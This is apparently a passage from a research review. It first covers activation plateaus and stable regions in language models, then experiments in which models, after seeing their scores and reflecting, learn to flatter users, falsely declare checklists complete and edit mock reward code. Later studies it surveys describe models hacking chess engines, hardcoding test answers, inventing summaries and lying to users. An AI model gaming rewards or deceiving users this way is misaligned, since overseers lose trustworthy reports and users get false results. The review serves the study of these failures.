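Janiak and colleagues studied what lies between two plateaus. They took the activations A and B of two prompts, at the last token after the first layer, and moved in a straight line from one to the other. If F stands for the rest of the model, the change in its final-layer activation is:

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

The activation is A at α = 0 and B at α = 1. The earlier tokens remain those of the first prompt. The team calculated d at 50 values of α and divided each result by d(1), so every curve runs from 0 to 1.

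One dissimilar pair was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" in place of "very". The small model Qwen2-0.5B predicts "quiet" after the first and "a" after the second. The curve stayed flat near A, jumped, and then stayed flat near B. The difference between the model's scores for "quiet" and "a" followed a similar curve, so the jump reflects a real change in what the model would write.

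For a similar pair, "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the same sentence ending in "dust", the curve was close to a straight line. Janiak and colleagues infer that the two similar prompts lie in the same stable region and the two dissimilar prompts in separate ones.

The flat-jump-flat curve is good evidence of two regions with a boundary between them. The straight line is weaker evidence of a shared region, because dividing by d(1) removes information about how far the output moved in total. Models with random weights, which have no stable regions, produce nearly straight lines too.

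The evidence linking the regions to meaning is weaker still. It rests partly on six pairs that the team wrote, and their labels are debatable. For example, "call her" and "call him" count as dissimilar, while "pages of" and "pages in" count as similar. The team also sorted a large sample of prompt pairs by their steepest slope, which would be 1 for a straight line. Pairs with a maximum below 1.2 consistently ended in the same token, and pairs with a maximum above 10 ended in different ones. Janiak and colleagues treat this as support for semantic regions, but many of the low-slope pairs had nothing in common except a final "the", "and" or comma. After a single layer, an activation probably still reflects mostly its own token, so the result may be due to shared tokens rather than shared meaning. In the abstract of the workshop version, Janiak and colleagues claim only that the regions "may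 correspond to semantic distinctions".

### Size, training and polytopes

Janiak and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of unrelated 10-token prompts from English books and ran them through two families of open models, OLMo (1 and 7 billion parameters) and Qwen2 (0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion). In both families, boundaries were sharper in larger models, where the median curve had a sharper jump.

Training also steepened the curves, which were almost straight in OLMo models with random weights. The steepening levelled off earlier in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the larger one. To see what was changing, the team took flat slices of activation space, each passing through three real activations, and coloured each point by how closely its output matched the output from each of the three. As training went on, the slices changed from smooth gradients to blocks of solid colour with sharp edges. In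 some slices, regions appeared to split, so the steeper curves could come from new boundaries as well as sharper ones.

The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make finer distinctions even between very similar prompts. If so, this difference, which was the first evidence for semantic regions, may shrink as models improve. The team also saw similar regions in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Gemma, and did not explain the exception.

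They also compared stable regions with polytopes, an older way to divide up a network's activation space. In a network of simple on-off units, a polytope is a region where no unit switches, so the network's output is a linear function of its input. Feed-forward blocks contain units called gates, whose values can be positive or negative. In Qwen2-0.5B, the path between two prompts typically crossed one stable-region boundary, while hundreds or thousands of gates in the last layer changed sign.

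This count leaves out the other layers and any gate that switched and then switched back, so the true number of polytope boundaries is higher. The count is strong evidence that a path through a stable region can cross many polytopes, but it does not measure a region's volume or the number of regions. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence about size is indirect.

### How plateaus form

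Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, looked for what causes the plateaus in GPT-2 Large, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the last token. Each successive layer made the plateaus flatter and the boundary between them sharper. When they held the output of the attention blocks constant along the whole path between the two prompts, little changed, but holding the output of the feed-forward blocks constant removed the plateaus completely.

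They found that feed-forward blocks respond more strongly to changes at the boundary than on either side of it, and that this effect roughly multiplies from layer to layer. A toy calculation shows how a mild effect could become a sharp jump. In it, each layer moves a point on the path from position x to 3x² − 2x³, where 0 is the first activation and 1 is the second. The endpoints and the midpoint do not move, but a point at 0.30 moves to 0.22 after one layer, 0.12 after two and 0.04 after three. The slope at the midpoint is 1.5 after one layer and about 58 after ten.

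This mechanism could also explain some of the sharpening with size. The larger OLMo model has 32 layers in which plateaus can form, while the smaller one has 16. Depth cannot explain the sharpening during training, or any difference between the two larger Qwen2 models, which both have 28 layers.

Shinkle and Heimersheim also found that more neurons switched sign per unit of distance at the plateau boundary than elsewhere on the path. This suggests that polytope boundaries are denser where stable regions meet. The 2024 count could not show this because it compared only the two ends of each path.

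In *Transformer Dynamics*, a separate 2025 paper on the residual stream, researchers moved a model's internal state to different points and followed it through later layers. They interpret the results as a sign that models maintain stable paths and may correct errors along them. This is compatible with plateaus, though the study is not a replication.

No independent team appears to have repeated either cohort paper's experiments as of December 2026. Heimersheim co-wrote most of the direct follow-up work.

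### Can plateaus reveal features?

The original hope was to identify which directions are a model's features from how the model responds to perturbations. *Finding features in Transformers* (2026), a preliminary update, compares SAE directions with contrastive directions, which are average differences between activations for matched prompts, such as the same sentences in English and Mandarin. In three models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller perturbations ended the plateau along contrastive directions than along random ones. SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones. The update presents this as confirmation of the cohort's result, but Giglemiani and colleagues tested combinations of latents, not single ones.

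Three months later, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, reported a more favourable result for SAEs. They asked whether a model responds more to a single direction than to a mixture of two. If x and y are the amounts of the two directions needed to end the plateau together, each divided by the amount needed alone, their model is:

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

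If p = 2, mixtures are as effective as single directions. A higher p means a mixture needs a larger perturbation to have the same effect, as expected if the model responds to features and suppresses mixtures of them. The average p was 2.42 for contrastive directions and 2.28 for the most active SAE latents, but only 2.03 to 2.05 for three kinds of control. The contrastive result held in models from six families, including Gemma-2-9B. That model also showed plateaus, so the exception from 2024 may have depended on the method or the particular Gemma model.

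The two results for SAEs can both be right. The later measure divides out how sensitive the model is to each direction, so a direction can have a weak effect and still have more than its mixtures. The advantage is modest. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as long as either direction alone. That is about 5% longer at the contrastive median of p = 2.30, compared with 41% if each direction had a fully independent threshold.

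Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true value of p is probably higher, because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the exact feature directions and fell towards 2 for directions rotated further away from them. The researchers also accept that plateaus might reflect general robustness, or a tendency to pull activations back towards the range the model normally produces, rather than the correction of individual features. In early attempts to find features, they searched for directions with a high p, but the directions they found did not otherwise behave like features.

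## Behavioural tests of reward hacking through reflection

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means earning a high reward in a way the task's designer did not intend. In 2016, an AI agent in a boat-racing game kept collecting rewards at checkpoints and never finished the race. McKee-Reid and colleagues asked whether a language model that answers honestly at first starts gaming a task once it sees its score and can try again.

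### Five tasks, from flattery to tampering

The team took its tasks from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), in which Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that reward increasingly serious gaming, to see whether mild forms lead to worse ones. Some models went on to falsify checklists or rewrite the function that computes their reward. But these were "helpful-only" models, which had no training to be harmless, and the researchers had deliberately trained them to game tasks. Denison and colleagues speculated that the worst strategies might be too complex for a model to find by exploring. McKee-Reid and colleagues tested this with ordinary OpenAI models, which the company had trained to be helpful, harmless and honest.

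| Task | What the user asks for | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Philosophical sycophancy | An answer to a multiple-choice question, after describing their own views | Agreeing with the user |
| 2. Tool-use flattery | A rating out of 5 for deliberately bad poems, meant for a graduate school application | A rating of 3 or more |
| 3. Nudged rubric modification | Confirmation that a checklist for an expensive training run is complete, when it is not | Saying that it is complete, despite a note that the user will double-check |
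| 4. Insubordinate rubric modification | The same, with a differently presented checklist | Saying that it is complete |
| 5. Reward tampering | The number of training rounds so far, which no file records | Changing a mock copy of the model's reward code so that it gives a higher reward |

The first task originally used political questions, which the team replaced to comply with OpenAI's rules on fine-tuning. In the prompts, the team told the model that helpful, harmless answers score highest, although only gaming actually earned a high score. They also told it that neither the user nor the training process could see its private reasoning.

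### Gaming after reflection

The team calls its method in-context reinforcement learning (ICRL). Ordinary reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, whereas ICRL changes only the text in front of the model:

1. The model attempts the task.
2. The researchers show it the reward it earned.
3. If the reward is below a threshold, they ask the model to reflect on how it could do better.
4. The model tries again, with its earlier attempts and reflections still in view.

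The cycle repeats until an attempt reaches the threshold or the model runs out of attempts. The whole sequence is a rollout.

The main result comes from the fourth task. GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of the four models, never gamed it in 10,240 single attempts, but did so in 2% of rollouts with reflection. For the other three models (GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview), reflection raised the rate from just above zero to as much as 97%. More capable models, such as o1-preview, tended to game the task more often and after fewer reflections. McKee-Reid and colleagues used 512 rollouts for GPT-4o-mini, 128 for GPT-4o and 32 for each o1 model and, according to an earlier version of the paper, repeated each set three times. The exact o1 figures are rough, because one rollout in a set of 32 changes the rate by about three percentage points, but the increase from near zero is far too large to be noise.

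Extra attempts alone cannot explain the result for GPT-4o-mini, so the feedback and reflection must have helped. Zero successes in 10,240 attempts puts the true success rate below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence. Ten independent attempts at that rate would produce a success at most 0.3% of the time, well below the observed 2%.

However, the feedback also makes the exploit easy to find. The checklist task ends with the model recording whether the list is complete. If the model answers honestly, gets a low score and then has to think of an improvement, the obvious change is to give the opposite answer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models will give up an honest answer under pressure than that they can discover complicated exploits.

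The main text and appendix also seem to differ on what counted as success. The main text describes the task as requiring the model to edit the checklist so that the work looks finished. According to the appendix, however, falsely stating that the list is complete earns the full reward, and the team tracked checklist edits separately. The headline rates therefore probably include cases where the model made the false statement without editing the list.

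Only some of the successes were planned deceptions. In one transcript, which the team describes as cherry-picked, GPT-4o-mini first reports honestly that the checklist is incomplete, then plans to deceive the user and does so. This copy of the model had already received some training on the first two tasks. In other transcripts, the model tries to finish the outstanding items itself, although it was told in the prompt that it is too late.

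GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also learned to game the first three tasks through reflection, and GPT-4o again did so more often and sooner. Neither model ever tampered with its reward through reflection alone, but with only 512 rollouts for GPT-4o-mini and 128 for GPT-4o, the true rates could still be as high as about 0.6% and 2.3% respectively. The team did not run this test on the o1 models, so it is unknown whether reflection would have led them to tamper.

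### Training on the successful attempts

The second experiment tested whether reflection during training makes a model more likely to game new tasks. The team used expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which they sampled many attempts, kept those with a high reward, and fine-tuned the model on them. They trained GPT-4o-mini on the first task, used the resulting model to generate examples for the second, and continued this way through the fourth. They kept reward tampering out of training and used it as the final test.

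In one version of the training, the model had a single attempt at each prompt. In the other, it had up to five attempts with reflection, and the team kept only the attempt that succeeded. Both versions had a budget of 2.2 million output tokens over the four tasks, including 1.5 million for the third. If a task produced fewer than 10 successful examples, the team stopped the run. They tested the trained models without reflection, using 1,024 single attempts per task.

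Tampering appeared in two of the three runs trained with ICRL, though very rarely, and in none of the three trained with single attempts. The number of training examples shows how fragile this comparison is:

| Training task | Single attempts: runs 1, 2, 3 | ICRL: runs 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical sycophancy | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Tool-use flattery | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
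| Nudged rubric modification | stopped, stopped, 19 | 12, 45, 5 (stopped) |
| Insubordinate rubric modification | –, –, 342 | 78, 144, – |

Only one single-attempt run and two ICRL runs completed the training. The appendix charts show a tampering rate of zero for the later stages of the two stopped single-attempt runs, but those models never had the later training, so the zeros are not evidence that they would not have tampered. Even across all six runs, the difference could easily be chance. If two of the six were going to produce tampering regardless of the method, both would fall in the ICRL group one time in five.

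In the one single-attempt run that finished, after training on just 19 examples of the third task, the model falsely declared the list complete in 85% of attempts at the fourth, up from about 1%. So single-attempt training can also spread gaming to a new task if it finds enough examples to learn from. The model did not edit the checklist to hide the lie in any of those attempts. After the final stage of training, the same model never tampered in 1,024 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. Tampering was also very rare after ICRL training, so the two methods may not differ on this measure.

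The experiment gives somewhat better support to the narrower claim that reflection helps find examples when gaming is rare. On the third task, two of three ICRL runs found enough examples to continue, compared with one of three single-attempt runs. On the first task, which the untrained model already gamed in 61% of single attempts, ICRL produced far fewer examples, presumably because reflections and failed attempts used up tokens. But the counts vary widely between runs that differ only in random seed, and three runs are too few to measure the advantage.

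McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the small scale limits how far the result applies to real training. They fine-tuned only one model, with OpenAI's default settings, because of the cost. Their tasks also offered no honest way to earn a high reward, so every example on the checklist tasks taught the model to game. In real training, gaming would probably make up a small share of the rewarded examples. The team notes that Denison and colleagues found similar behaviour in a version of the tasks that partly corrects for this, but that study used different models and a different training budget.

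### Do more capable models game more?

The 2024 rates describe models that OpenAI has since replaced. The trend across models would matter more if it had continued, because better models would then be harder to trust with an imperfect score. Later studies partly support the trend. Training a model to reason seems to increase gaming, but greater capability does not always do so.

An early sign came from *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, a 2025 experiment in which researchers instructed models to win against a chess engine. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, often hacked the test by default. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. This resembles the cohort's result in that the weaker models needed a signal that the honest approach had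 failed.

The best evidence on reasoning comes from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026), which uses eight settings, most of them unrelated to coding. In one, a customer service agent can raise its ratings by not sending the rating link to angry customers. In another, a model has to summarise a set of articles but one file is empty, and it can pass the automatic check by inventing a summary. All the frontier models tested gamed most of the settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did so most, and two Claude models did so least.

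They then compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming rose in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% elsewhere. Because the two models in each pair share a starting point, this is much stronger evidence than a comparison between unrelated systems. Part of the increase may come from greater skill, though, because some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to cheat.

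Giving a model more time to think had a smaller effect. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested at two levels of effort gamed more at the higher one, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with reasoning switched off as at any other level. Unlike ICRL, longer thinking gives the model no score to react to, and in the cohort's experiment the score may well have changed behaviour more than the reflection did.

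Results from comparisons of successive models are more mixed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a test of models that use tools, reports exploit rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained heavily with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3, from the same family, had a rate of 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such tests, treats the comparison between the two DeepSeek models as suggestive evidence about training in that family and does not infer any general effect of scale.

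In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found no significant trend in reward hacking over time on 154 hard programming problems. They updated the study in May 2026 with models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, reward hacking fell as capability rose. The researchers caution that better models may have less need to cheat on a fixed set of problems, and may still cheat on harder ones.

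Their results for commercial coding agents support this caution. On 145 problems with fair tests, the agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote the expected answers directly into their code at most 2.1% of the time. On nine problems whose tests rejected some valid solutions, they did so 22% to 44% of the time. Nine problems is a very small sample, but it makes sense that models cheat much more when honest work cannot pass, as was the case in all of the cohort's tasks.

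Anthropic also tests its models on coding problems that have no honest solution. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the company's results, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of them and the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 on 45%. When told not to cheat, Mythos Preview still cheated on 20% and Opus 4.6 on 37.5%.

By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* system card, a safety report that accompanies the release, describes the model as more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. This is a broader category than reward hacking and includes getting around restrictions and sometimes lying to users. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the most common type of misbehaviour at about 0.25% of real coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees, which could still mean many incidents across a large number of users.

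These rates depend heavily on the test. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) measured cheating in 21 text games and found that a model's behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. A low rate can also be accidental. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), models that seemed to accept interruption safely had misunderstood the environment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability, partly because models may recognise that they are being tested.

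The study closest to the cohort's method is *COBALT* (2026), which cites the paper by McKee-Reid and colleagues. It gave models several rounds of feedback on their code, some of it from incorrect tests, so a model sometimes had to keep a correct program despite being told that it had failed. Even the latest models tested often changed their programs to satisfy the faulty tests. Extra training on such cases reduced the problem but did not remove it. Gaming in response to feedback therefore continued in models newer than those of 2024, but none of these studies measured whether newer models need fewer rounds of reflection to start gaming, which was the other half of the trend the cohort reported.
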